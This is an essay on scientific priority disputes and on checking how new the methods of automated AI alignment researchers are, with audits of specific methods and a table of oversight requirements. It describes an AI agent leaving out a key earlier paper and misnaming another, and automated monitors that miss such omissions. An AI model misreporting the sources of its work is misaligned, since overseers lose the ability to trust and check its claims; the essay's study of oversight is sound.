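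The lists of multiple discoveries show that independent discovery happens often, but not what share of discoveries it accounts for, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. So they can't support the claim in *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, that most inventions have had more than one independent inventor. The compilers also had to take it on trust that many of the discoveries were independent.

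The number of cases also depends on how broadly one describes an invention. Brian Potter's article *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives the example of the integrated circuit, for which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both sought patents in 1959. Kilby joined the parts of his circuit with fine wires, while Noyce printed the connections onto the chip. They made the same invention if it is described as "a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor", but not if the connections count as part of the core mechanism. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued similarly in 1959 that no two of the dozen men credited with discovering the conservation of energy at around the same time had said the same thing.

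A better measurement comes from structural biology, the study of the 3D shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each new structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The database records the day a team deposits its structure and the day the structure becomes public, usually two to six months later. Competing scientists can't see it until then. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar structure before any of them was public. They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

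One race was over how two proteins fit together in an enzyme system that helps to clear toxins:

| Step | University of California, Irvine | Leiden University |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the data | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 |
| Deposited the structure | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 |
| Structure became public | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 |

The Leiden team wrote that the position its rivals had found was "essentially identical with ours". A suspicious reader who saw only the bottom row could conclude that Leiden had copied. The row above it shows that Leiden deposited its structure eleven weeks before anyone outside the Irvine team could see Irvine's, which rules out copying unless there was a leak.

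The 5% figure is only a rough guide for alignment research. It misses a lot of overlap because it covers only races in which both teams had finished. But a protein has one correct shape, while two people with the same idea for reducing sycophancy could carry it out in many ways. Even a low rate produces many matches when the output is large. Hill and Stein estimate that a team that has submitted its paper has about a 3% chance of a rival publishing first (the structural biologists they surveyed guessed 27%). If 3% of the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' AARs matched somebody's unpublished work by coincidence, there would be about 48 matches without any copying.

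Independence also comes in degrees, because a team can start on its own and finish with help from a rival's published work. Some teams had run their experiments but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Hill and Stein found that these teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams whose rivals published later in the process, and were more likely to use the published structure to help solve their own.

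Similarity alone therefore can't prove copying. Its weight as evidence is the likelihood ratio of the match:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the match if copied) / (chance of the match if not copied)

For two teams working on one protein, the fraction is close to 1, since they should get the same shape whether or not one copied the other. It is larger when two works share a choice that nobody had to make. Suppose the workshop paper on "paraphrase spread" and the AAR's paper on "resonance auditing" both used exactly thirty phrasings and miscalculated the spread in the same unusual way. If one independent researcher in ten would choose thirty and one in fifty would make that mistake, both details would match by chance once in 500 times. If someone copying the paper would keep both details half the time, the fraction is 250. For the same reason, scholars look for shared errors when they reconstruct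 how scribes copied a text from one manuscript to another.

### Newton, Leibniz and the Royal Society

Isaac Newton worked out his version of calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and areas, in the mid-1660s but did not publish it then. Gottfried Leibniz developed his own version in the 1670s and published first, in 1684. In 1708 the Oxford mathematician John Keill, a supporter of Newton, strongly hinted in the Royal Society's journal that Leibniz was a plagiarist. Leibniz complained in 1711 to the Society, whose president was Newton.

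The Royal Society set up a committee to inspect "the Books and papers of the Society", according to the title of its *Report of the committee of the Royall Society*. The committee never asked Leibniz for his side of the story. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers Relating to the dispute Respecting the Invention of Fluxions*, Newton's own papers show that he searched his records for passages that seemed to support him, presented a selection at an April 1712 meeting that endorsed his claims, and then drafted the Society's judgement himself. In January 1713 the Society gave away the resulting book, which was "almost entirely the work of the man it claimed to vindicate". Newton also wrote an anonymous review of the affair in the Society's journal in 1715.

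In a draft that The Newton Project has transcribed, Newton wrote that "second Inventors have no right" and that Leibniz therefore had to prove he was first. This confuses who came first with who copied. The committee was right that Newton came first, as his early manuscripts largely confirm, but Leibniz could have been second and still have done the work himself.

To show that Leibniz had copied Newton, his accusers needed proof that he had seen Newton's method. On a visit to London in October 1676, Leibniz did make extracts from *De analysi*, an unpublished tract that Newton had shown to a few people in 1669. Newton suspected this but couldn't prove it, and the extracts only came to light in 1849. But the historian Eberhard Knobloch reports that Leibniz copied only the passages about infinite series, and by then he already had much of his calculus. A history page from the Mathematical Association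 of America dates his first use of the modern integral notation, ∫f(x)dx, to a manuscript of 21 November 1675, which also contains the product rule.

That evidence isn't perfect. A friend working with Leibniz had received a copy of Newton's tract in May 1675, and Leibniz later backdated some of his notes. Most historians now accept that the two men invented calculus independently, but they rely on a large body of drafts and letters rather than a single decisive document.

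Newton's supporters also accused Leibniz of disguising derivative work, arguing that he had merely invented a new notation for Newton's ideas. The published papers couldn't settle this, because each man's method translates into the other's. Leibniz's drafts are more informative, because they show him struggling with his notation while he was still working out the method. They also show that he started from the summing of areas, whereas Newton started from rates of change. Someone who was only rewording a finished method would not have needed to work it out this way.

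Leibniz had rediscovered other people's work before. In London in 1673 he presented a method for handling series, and the mathematician John Pell told him it had appeared in a book three years earlier. Leibniz looked at the book, acknowledged the next day that Pell was right, and offered his draft notes, which contained details the book lacked. He probably could not have done more, but decades later, according to Knobloch, people in England still remembered him as a man who claimed results that others had already published.

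### Einstein, Hilbert and a printer's stamp

In November 1915 Albert Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert were both trying to complete general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They needed field equations, which relate the curvature of space and time to the matter in it. Einstein published one version on 11 November and corrected it on 25 November:

11 November: G_im = −κ T_im

25 November: G_im = −κ (T_im − ½ g_im T)

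Here G_im describes curvature, T_im describes matter and energy, g_im describes the geometry of space and time, κ is a constant, and T is a single quantity calculated from T_im. The correction adds one term, usually called the trace term. Hilbert's published paper contains essentially equivalent equations and is dated 20 November. Hilbert had also sent Einstein a draft or summary of his work by 18 November. For decades historians believed that Hilbert had finished five days before Einstein, so it seemed possible that Einstein had taken the missing term from him.

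The historian Leo Corry then found a set of proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped by the printer on 6 December 1915, in a Göttingen archive. He published an analysis of them in 1997 with Jürgen Renn and John Stachel. As Renn and Stachel (2007) explain, the proofs do not include the explicit field equations, and the theory in them is in many ways closer to Einstein's earlier attempts than to general relativity. Hilbert changed his paper only after Einstein's had appeared on 2 December. Hilbert's came out the following March, still dated 20 November.

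Suspicion then fell on Hilbert. In his published paper, he gave the explicit equations, said that they follow without calculation, and supported this with an argument that doesn't work. When he republished the paper in 1924, he replaced the argument with an outline of a calculation. A correct formula with a faulty derivation may be a sign that the writer already knew the answer. But Hilbert cited Einstein's paper in his own and said that the equations agreed with Einstein's theory, so he did not conceal the connection.

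The physicist Friedwart Winterberg rejected the new account. Someone had cut away part of one sheet of the proofs, and he argued in *On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute* that the analysis was worthless as evidence because it had not mentioned this. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Short Statement in Response to Friedrich Winterberg* replied that Renn and Stachel had discussed the gap in 1999, and that Winterberg had not addressed the differences between the theory in the proofs and the one Hilbert published. Renn was not predisposed to favor Einstein. Winterberg quotes him as telling the Washington Post in 1997, "I had personally come to the conclusion that Einstein plagiarized Hilbert", apparently about what he had believed before he studied the proofs.

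The gap matters only if the missing piece contained the explicit equations. Sauer (2005), in *Einstein Equations and Hilbert Action*, tried to reconstruct the piece from the surrounding argument. He concluded that it probably defined the curvature quantity on which Hilbert's theory rests, and he found it highly implausible that the piece contained the explicit equations.

Sauer also reports general agreement that the proofs show Einstein did not take the trace term from Hilbert's paper. Historians still disagreed about whether Hilbert took his main clues from Einstein or found the equations himself. He could have found them himself because he had started from a general principle that implied them once he specified the curvature quantity. Whether he "had" the equations in November therefore depends partly on whether it counts to have a principle that implies them without stating them.

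### The evidence that settled the disputes

Dated records did the most to settle both disputes, but only when the person who stood to gain did not control the date. Hilbert chose the date on his published paper, which misled historians for about eighty years, and Leibniz could alter his own notes. The printer in Göttingen had no stake in who discovered general relativity, so the printer's stamp is better evidence than Hilbert's date or Leibniz's notes. The Protein Data Bank's deposit dates are good evidence for the same reason.

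Proof of access turned out to be much weaker evidence. Leibniz had read part of Newton's tract and Einstein had seen at least a summary of Hilbert's theory, but historians have largely cleared both men of copying. Their judgment depended on whether the pages each man saw contained the disputed idea, and whether he already had the idea before he saw them.

Neither case involved a shared error. Hilbert's faulty argument comes closest to evidence of copying, but it is only suggestive, because mathematicians often see that a result is true before they can prove it.

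An impartial judge might have agreed with the Royal Society that Newton was first, but would presumably also have asked to see Leibniz's drafts, which were the best evidence on whether he had copied. The committee saw papers that one side had selected, so even careful members would have had trouble judging fairly whether he had.

### When the author has read nearly everything

Leibniz could plausibly say that he had never seen a particular manuscript, but nobody can say that with confidence about a model trained on most of the published literature. To see how much this changes, let *a* be the chance that an author had access to the source paper, *c* the chance that an author with access reuses its idea without credit, and *r* the chance that the author reaches the idea by their own reasoning. Once a match turns up,

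odds of copying = a × c / r

Suppose *c* is 2% and *r* is 1%:

| Author | Access (*a*) | Chance that the idea was copied |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has read 5% of the field | 5% | 9% |
| A model trained on 95% of the field | 95% | 66% |
| A model that cannot have seen the source | 0% | 0% |

The figures are invented, and *c* and *r* probably differ between people and models. A model may learn very little from an obscure paper that appears once in its training data, which would lower *c*. A stronger model can also work out more ideas independently, which would raise *r*. If *r* were 10%, the 66% would fall to 16%. So broad access doesn't show that a model copied, but it removes the usual reason for believing a claim of independence. The claim then deserves little weight unless the training data or the dates rule out the source. Tests of what a model was trained on rarely show whether the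 training data included the source of a reworded idea.

Shared odd details are also harder to interpret, because many human researchers now write and program with the same few models. An AAR's paper and a human's paper could share a peculiar phrase or a strange default setting because the same model contributed to both.

Newton's demand that the accused prove his innocence was harsh on Leibniz, who complained in 1716 that he would have to search through letters from thirty or forty years earlier, many of them lost. The demand is more reasonable for a company that runs AARs, because the company can log everything its agents read and knows what it trained them on, and a wrong verdict doesn't ruin a person's reputation. But a company that searches its own records and reports only what it chooses is doing what Newton did in 1712, so somebody else needs to be able to search those records too.

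### A new proof with too little credit

The quantum Yang–Mills proof that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026 is neither original nor stolen, though priority disputes encourage people to treat a result as one or the other. It proves that a theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a prize of a million dollars. The committee led by Douglas and Gross found that the proof was correct but did not adequately credit earlier work.

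The theorem was new, so checking only whether anyone had proved it before would have missed the problem. An overseer also has to check which parts of a result came from earlier work and whether the paper credits that work. This doesn't require knowing what the model had read. If a proof depends on an earlier construction, the paper should credit that construction whether the model saw it in training, found it in a search or worked it out again.

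The committee also handled the claim more carefully than the Royal Society had handled Newton's. Like Newton, OpenAI had chosen how others should judge its claim, but the committee replaced the company's test with stricter ones. Its members were not entirely disinterested, since physicists may care a good deal about whether their field gets credit. That is a reason for them to publish the details of what is missing, so that others can check, but it is a much smaller conflict of interest than judging one's own claim.

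Credit that is missing at the start may be hard to restore. Hill and Stein found that in the structural biology races, a high-reputation lab that beat a relatively unknown one received 65% of the two papers' combined citations, while an unknown lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A famous company that announces a result with an incomplete reference list will probably draw attention away from little-known sources in a similar way, even if it corrects the list later.

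### Whose name goes on the paper?

Mathematicians also disagree about who should count as the author of such work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for people. According to The Next Web, it also advises mathematicians to disclose all use of AI tools and take personal responsibility for their results. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that 16 researchers from 15 universities published the declaration, partly because nobody could easily tell a new AI proof from "a clever reworking of existing work without proper attribution".

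*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the mathematics and AI blog Silicon Reckoner, mentions several mathematicians who did not sign the declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. The post defends the declaration's position as a political statement and concedes that this position doesn't follow from any universal concept of an author.

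Authorship rules should probably be chosen for their practical effects. An overseer who suspects a hidden source needs someone who can answer questions about it. A human author can take responsibility but may not know what the model read. A company may be able to check the logs and training data, but it has an interest in the answer. A model can describe how it reached a result, but its description is not a record, and the model can't be held responsible for omissions. To make sources traceable, a paper therefore needs a named person who is responsible for the references and a company that will open its records to that person and to outside reviewers, whoever is listed as an author.

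The byline also shows only who gets credit for the new part of a result. Leila Sloman, writing in Scientific American, quotes a complaint that mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI "are having their work used for this purpose without their consent". Whether the byline lists an AI system, a company or another mathematician, they get credit only if somebody traces the idea back to their work and cites it.

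## How new is the output of today's automated alignment researchers?

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AARs beat experienced human researchers at alignment tasks. An agent can outperform people by using existing ideas, so these results don't show how much of the work was new.

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave nine AARs the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A small teacher model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a larger student model trains on those labels. The aim is for the student to perform as well as if every label had been correct. The teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is

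performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the student achieves with correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% then scores 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% scores 0.97. Two human researchers got 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods. The AARs got 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

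That score came from a dataset of chat responses. Anthropic reports that the same method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. Another method had scored 0.78 on the chat data, but on Anthropic's own training system it improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, a gain within the noise.

Wen and colleagues tracked how varied and complicated the ideas were, but did not measure how much they differed from earlier literature. They found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and called a few "alien". Chen and colleagues did measure novelty in their August study, in which AARs proposed 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures.

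### Most of the methods follow published ones

The August AARs worked from the librarian agents' survey, which gives each earlier method's main idea, its steps in order, the settings needed to repeat it and its source. In a separate test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues cut off the AARs' internet access. The best method closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score when the AARs had the survey, and 20.7% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differ by more than these two figures do, so the test only suggests that the agents depend on published methods.

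The AARs relied mostly on one training method for each of the ten failures, though on two of them they switched to a different one partway through because it scored better. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and co-authors. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and most of these used one version, also from 2023.

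The category is broad, so this doesn't mean that 98% of the sycophancy methods were copies. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods, including the winning one, also pushed the model's internal activity away from sycophancy, typically to create a better teacher for the model to imitate. The rules also limited the choice of methods, because AARs could not use a stronger model to write training data, and half an hour on one processor is too short for most reinforcement learning.

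Chen and colleagues measured the variety of methods with Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of recent methods that belong to the first family, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. H is 0 bits if all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. In one experiment on jailbreaks, variety began at 1.9 bits when five AARs each started from a different human idea, and at 1.5 bits when all five shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both groups were near 0.4 bits in the second half of the runs. For comparison, H is 0.44 bits when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.

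Wen and colleagues gave each of the April AARs a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and scored much lower, although they still nearly tripled the human score. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

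By August that role had shrunk. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the AARs chose their own direction, and the two sets performed about equally well. So on well-studied failures, AARs may no longer need people to tell them where to start. But the AARs in both sets had read the survey, and choosing a good direction from a list of published ones is a different skill from coming up with one.

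### A novelty score from three Claude models

Chen and colleagues scored novelty on two scales from 1 to 100. Dissimilarity measures how far a method is from anything in the literature. Surprise measures how unlikely it is that a researcher who knows the literature would come up with the method. Patent examiners separate novelty from obviousness in much the same way.

| Score | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
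|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Essentially identical to a published technique | The field's default method |
| 21–40 | A close variant with minor changes | An obvious combination of standard techniques |
| 41–60 | Related to known techniques, but with a substantial part or combination that no single earlier method has | A sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious |
| 61–80 | Substantially different from the nearest earlier work | A combination or component that most researchers would not think to try |
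| 81–100 | No close counterpart in the literature | A new training signal that a literature search does not turn up |

The judges, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, each scored every idea twice, and an idea's final score was the average of the six. They could search the web and had to name the papers they compared an idea with. Before giving a high score, they had to look for earlier work that undercut the idea's novelty. They considered only the training signal, the objective and how the method builds its data, and ignored how complicated the method was and whether it worked.

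Chen and colleagues compared three groups of ideas, all for the seven failures that human researchers had chosen to work on:

- the 30 ideas that 28 human researchers submitted
- a sample of ordinary AAR methods, with as many per failure as the humans had submitted
- the seven winning AAR methods, one per failure

They then repeated the search on two of the failures with a filter. An AAR could train a method only if Sonnet 5 gave it more than 60 for surprise. The novelty scores were:

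| Failure | Human ideas | Winning AAR method | Winning AAR method with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

Without the filter, the winning AAR methods were about as novel as the human ideas, and neither group was far from published work. All four scores fall near the line between a close variant and a method with a substantial new part. The human researchers had at most eight hours per idea and worked under the same restrictions as the AARs, so their scores probably understate how original they can be.

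With the filter, both winners moved up to the band for substantially different methods, but greater novelty did not reliably make them safer. In the behaviour audits, only the power-seeking method improved, and the sycophancy method was barely better than no training.

The rise in novelty scores is hard to interpret because Sonnet 5 both ran the filter and helped score the winners. But its ratings can't explain the whole rise. If it gave the filtered sycophancy method 75, the other two judges must still have averaged about 58 for the overall score to be 64. However, one of them, Opus 4.8, is the model that proposed the methods, and all three come from one developer, so they may well share blind spots. The AARs could also resubmit rejected proposals without limit, which gives a weak idea many chances to pass the filter.

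Chen and colleagues do not report checking the novelty scores against human experts' judgments. The scores are good evidence that the filter led to methods that Claude models rate as more novel, but weaker evidence that those methods differed more from published work, because a judge's search can miss the source paper.

Complicated methods may also score too high on dissimilarity. The AARs' methods became more complex during every run, and a combination that no single earlier paper contains can score 41 or more. Ten optional standard components allow 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody will have published. The surprise scale partly guards against this, since an obvious combination should score no higher than 40.

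Neither of Anthropic's studies had experts search for the sources of the AARs' methods, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did for 50 older documents, so there is no AAR equivalent of their 24%. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to these AARs, because Gupta and Pruthi's documents came from earlier models and often had no references, while these AARs had to read a survey and cite at least five works.

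### One remedy for deception under two names

Chen and colleagues print the best human idea and the best AAR idea for reducing deception. Both concern a small model that states a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradicts it under pressure, for instance when the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. The human researcher's title begins "Consistency training for honesty under pressure". The AAR called its method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". Despite the names, Chen and colleagues recognise the same core mechanism in both:

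1. Ask the model a question plainly and keep its answer.
2. Put the same question in a prompt that pressures the model to say something false.
3. Train the model to give its plain answer to the pressured prompt.

The details differ:

| | Human idea | AAR idea |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to train on | The model's own, written under a short instruction to be honest | The model's own |
| Main choice of prompts | Prompts on which the model gave in to pressure | Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true |
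| Protection against contradicting everything | Prompts in which the pressure favours the truth | The true half of each pair |
| Earlier consistency training cited | Two papers, one of which tested the same model | One paper, under the wrong title |

The method is ordinary fine-tuning on carefully paired examples, although "routing" suggests a part that sends different inputs along different paths. The pairs are meant to teach the model to correct false statements and accept true ones. Chen and colleagues identify this pairing as the main difference between the two ideas. It is a sensible refinement, and the method closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. But the human idea also used true statements as controls, and 55% of all the AARs' methods used matched pairs of some kind.

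The AAR's paper credits the mechanism, so it isn't disguised derivative work. Like the human researcher's paper, it cites 2024 work on the mechanism by James Chua and colleagues. The AAR calls their method "Behavioural Consistency Training" instead of its proper name, "bias-augmented consistency training", which the human researcher uses. It also wrongly dates the work to 2025, but gives the correct identifier, so a reader can still find it.

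More seriously, the AAR does not cite a 2025 paper by Alex Irpan and colleagues, which the human researcher does cite. Irpan and colleagues had already tested consistency training as a remedy for sycophancy on the same model, Gemma-2-2B. According to the human proposal, the model's score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 48.9 to about 62, with almost no loss of general knowledge. An overseer who read only the AAR's paper would not learn that the basic method had already worked on the same model for a related failure.

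The automated checks weren't designed to catch missing sources. One monitoring model compares each paper with its code and rejects the paper if it leaves out anything a reader would need to repeat the experiment. A reader can repeat an experiment without knowing what earlier work it resembles, so a paper can pass this check without naming the work it is closest to.

### An audit of "Overlap Density"

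The example that Wen and colleagues give of an "alien" idea is a method called "Overlap Density", which scored 0.75. It picks out half of the examples that the teacher model labelled and trains the student on those alone. To choose them, it gives each example four scores, using the student's embeddings of the texts:

1. Can a simple classifier, which has seen only other examples, predict the teacher's label from the embedding?
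2. Do the examples with the most similar embeddings have the same label?
3. Are there many other examples close by?
4. Was the teacher moderately confident, ideally putting the probability of one answer near 11% or 89%?

The method puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with different weights, and keeps the top half, balanced between the two labels.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had already used the name "overlap density" in work on the same problem, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They suppose that some examples contain an easy pattern, which both models can learn, and some contain a hard pattern, which only the student can learn. When an example contains both, the teacher can label it correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can use that label to learn the hard one. Overlap density is the share of examples in a dataset that contain both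 patterns.

Nobody can observe the patterns directly, so Shin and colleagues estimate which examples overlap. They first set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, and treat these as having only the hard pattern. They then give each remaining example *x* the score

overlap score = the largest value of |*x* · *h*| over all the hard-only examples *h*

where *x* and *h* are lists of numbers that represent the examples. A high score means that the example closely resembles at least one hard-only example, so it probably contains the hard pattern too. When several sources of data are available, their program draws more from the ones that seem to have the most overlap.

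A blog post by the research group EleutherAI, online by September 2024, describes a method closer to the AAR's. The group trained two kinds of simple classifier to predict the teacher's labels from the student's internal activity. One was logistic regression, which the AAR also used, and the other used the 50 nearest examples. EleutherAI then removed the 10% of examples where the classifier's prediction differed most from the teacher's label and trained the student on the rest.

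| Step | The AAR's "Overlap Density" | Shin and colleagues | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose training examples | Choose sources of data | Remove suspect labels |
| Use of the teacher's confidence | Prefers moderate confidence | Sets aside low-confidence examples | None in the filter |
| Use of the examples' representations | Checks whether a classifier and nearby examples agree with the label, and how many examples are nearby | Measures similarity to hard-only examples | Checks whether a classifier or nearby examples agree with the label |
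| What it keeps | The best half of the examples | More data from sources with high overlap | About 90% of the examples |
| Result | 0.75 on chat data | Sometimes better than choosing sources at random | Worse than ordinary training on the teacher's labels |

On Gupta and Pruthi's five-point scale, the method deserves about a 2 for similarity to Shin and colleagues' paper. The two share a name, a problem and the general aim of finding useful examples, but their steps mostly differ. A 3 seems fair for similarity to EleutherAI's post. The AAR's first two scores use the same principle as EleutherAI's filter, but the other two scores and the way of combining all four are not in the post.

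A strict reader could defend a 4, because researchers outside alignment have long looked for wrong labels in this way. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published "confident learning", which compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples. A reader who considers the first two scores central to the AAR's method would conclude that most of the method combines known techniques.

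The fourth score could be closer to Shin and colleagues' theory than it seems. In that theory, examples that leave the teacher very unsure have only the hard pattern, while some that it finds very easy have only the easy one. Preferring examples in the middle might be a rough way to find ones with both. But the reason given in the notes to the method's pseudocode is that very confident labels encourage shortcuts and very uncertain ones are mostly noise.

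We can't tell from the shared name alone whether the AAR took anything from the paper. "Density" is a natural word for a method that counts nearby examples, and "overlap" could describe agreement between the teacher's labels and the student's embeddings. But the same two-word phrase is unlikely to appear twice in such a small research area by coincidence. The paper had been public for more than a year, and a forum post, *The Overlap Paradigm*, had explained the term and offered software for measuring it. Perhaps the AAR had seen the phrase and used it for a mostly different procedure. The "resonance graph" was the opposite case, an old procedure with a new name.

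Wen and colleagues name no source when they describe the method, so working out who deserves credit depends on the project's other records. Anthropic has released the code and the starting directions that people gave the AARs, and Wen and colleagues say that AARs record their failed attempts by default. If a starting direction mentions Shin and colleagues, that would suggest a person supplied the term. If their paper appears only in an AAR's notes, the AAR had probably found or remembered it and someone left it out of the write-up. If the paper appears nowhere, the AAR may have learned the term in training or coined it independently.

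Whatever the records contain, "alien" is the wrong word for the main principle, since people had already tried it and found that it worked badly. EleutherAI tested its filters on 21 datasets, and they did poorly compared with ordinary training. The AAR may have improved on them by adding two more scores and keeping only half of the examples. Its success might also be specific to the chat data, for which it could submit results to the scoring server without limit. Wen and colleagues tried two of the AARs' methods on mathematics and code, but not "Overlap Density". An overseer who knew of EleutherAI's results would have had a good reason to ask for a test of "Overlap Density" on mathematics and code.

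### Human alignment researchers rename ideas too

Critics accused alignment researchers of renaming older work well before AI agents began doing alignment research. In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a series of forum posts that safety researchers who study the inner workings of AI models had become isolated from the rest of machine learning and, as a result, had reinvented or renamed some of its topics. One of his examples was their work on "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and on "superposition", a proposed explanation for them. Other researchers had already spent years studying "entangled" representations, in which one unit mixes several factors, and ways to disentangle them.

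Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's 2024 paper *Mechanistic?* gives a history of this divide between two communities that developed in parallel, an older one in natural language processing and a newer "mechanistic" one with roots in alignment. They trace the confusion over what "mechanistic" means to this split.

Sometimes a new word does mark a real distinction. Superposition is the specific hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Entanglement can also occur in a network with dimensions to spare, so superposition is at most one cause of it. That difference justifies a separate word, but it doesn't justify leaving out the older literature. The two critiques rely on examples and history, so we can't tell from them whether AARs rename ideas more often than people do.

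The habit still makes AAR papers harder to check. An AAR that learns a method from the newer literature will tend to cite that literature and repeat any omissions in it. An alignment researcher may then think the reference list is complete, while someone from the older field would immediately notice what is missing.

Much alignment research also never becomes a formal paper. Anthropic's April study and EleutherAI's experiments appeared as blog posts. Chen and colleagues took two of their tests for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) from a post on the AI Alignment Forum. An index of research papers could miss all of these, but Chen and colleagues' judges searched the open web, so they could have found them.

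No central catalogue combines a list of open questions with up-to-date progress on each, according to *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post lists several partial efforts, including a map of projects and a feed that uses AI to summarise new content and rate its novelty. It is a wish list rather than a survey, but an overseer who wants to know whether anyone has tried an idea evidently has to look in many places.

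Finding a post may not be enough to credit the right person. Shin and colleagues date EleutherAI's post to 2021, although it describes experiments on models that came out in 2024. *The Overlap Paradigm* presents itself as a summary of Shin and colleagues' paper, but it also proposes limiting what a model can learn by controlling the overlap in its training data. An AAR that used this proposal and cited only the paper would credit the wrong people.

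## What should overseers require before accepting a claim of novelty?

A reader can compare the steps of "Overlap Density" with older papers, but only the project's records could show where the name came from. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between output-focused evaluation, which examines what someone produced, and process-focused evaluation, which examines how they produced it. For example, one can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking into the professors' reputations and the peer review.

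Most judgements rely on both the output and the process that produced it. Carlsmith imagines a police investigator who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail is good evidence only if the suspect could not have made up such a story. Similarly, a careful paper with a long reference list suggests that a human author has read around the subject, because few people could write one otherwise. An AAR can write such a paper without having looked for the idea's source. Reviewers have a poor record of spotting hidden sources, and Carlsmith argues that process matters more as people get worse at judging the output.

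Overseers also have to check their own evaluation, because a search that finds nothing may just be a bad search. The requirements below cover the paper, the process and the evaluation, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| What it checks | Requirement | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Restate the core mechanism without coined names | Proposed |
| Paper | Have a separate searcher look for sources | One expert study, with no comparison group |
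| Paper | Ask source authors to confirm matches | One expert study |
| Paper | Compare with the nearest earlier method, tuned equally | Common in machine learning, only proposed as a check on novelty |
| Process | Keep provenance records | Tested on other flaws, not on hidden sources |
| Process | Freeze the method's description before the results | In use, benefit unmeasured |
| Process | Log every rejected submission | Proposed |
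| Evaluation | Plant items of known origin | Tested |
| Evaluation | Include human work | Tested for novelty judges, not for expert searches |
| Evaluation | Separate "source not found" from "new" | In use, benefit unmeasured |
| Evaluation | Group evidence by origin | Proposed |

### Checking the paper

The overseer first needs a plain description of the core mechanism, such as the list of steps that "resonance auditing" shares with the "paraphrase spread" paper. The description should leave out coined names, because an earlier paper is unlikely to contain them. It is safest to base the description on the code, since renaming a step doesn't change what the program does.

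*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a set of research tools, includes a checker called Scoop-Check that divides a claimed novelty into its problem framing, core mechanism, key insight and application domain, and compares each with earlier work. This is useful when an AAR brings in a technique from another field, because the application can be new even though the mechanism is old. Writing this four-part description takes one call to a language model, plus a few minutes for a person to check it against the code.

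The description has to stay detailed. Yang, Tao and Huang (2026), in *Idea2Prior*, tested three search tools on descriptions of published papers. Each tool could return up to five papers, and the table gives how often the right one was among them:

| Description | Idea2Prior | ChatGPT deep research | Gemini deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Less detailed | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
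| Short and vague | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

(Yang and colleagues credit ChatGPT with a seventh paper in the top row, under a counting convention.) Each row has ten descriptions, so the differences between tools mean little, but all three tools did much worse on vague descriptions. An overseer who removes the technical detail from an AAR's paper along with the jargon will probably make the source harder to find.

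Someone other than the AAR should search for earlier sources, and should get credit for finding one. Three reviewers missed the source of the "resonance graph" proposal, but the expert whom Gupta and Pruthi had told to look for copying found it. About a third of the suspicions that source authors answered in Gupta and Pruthi's study did not hold up, so the searcher should get credit only for a match that somebody else confirms.

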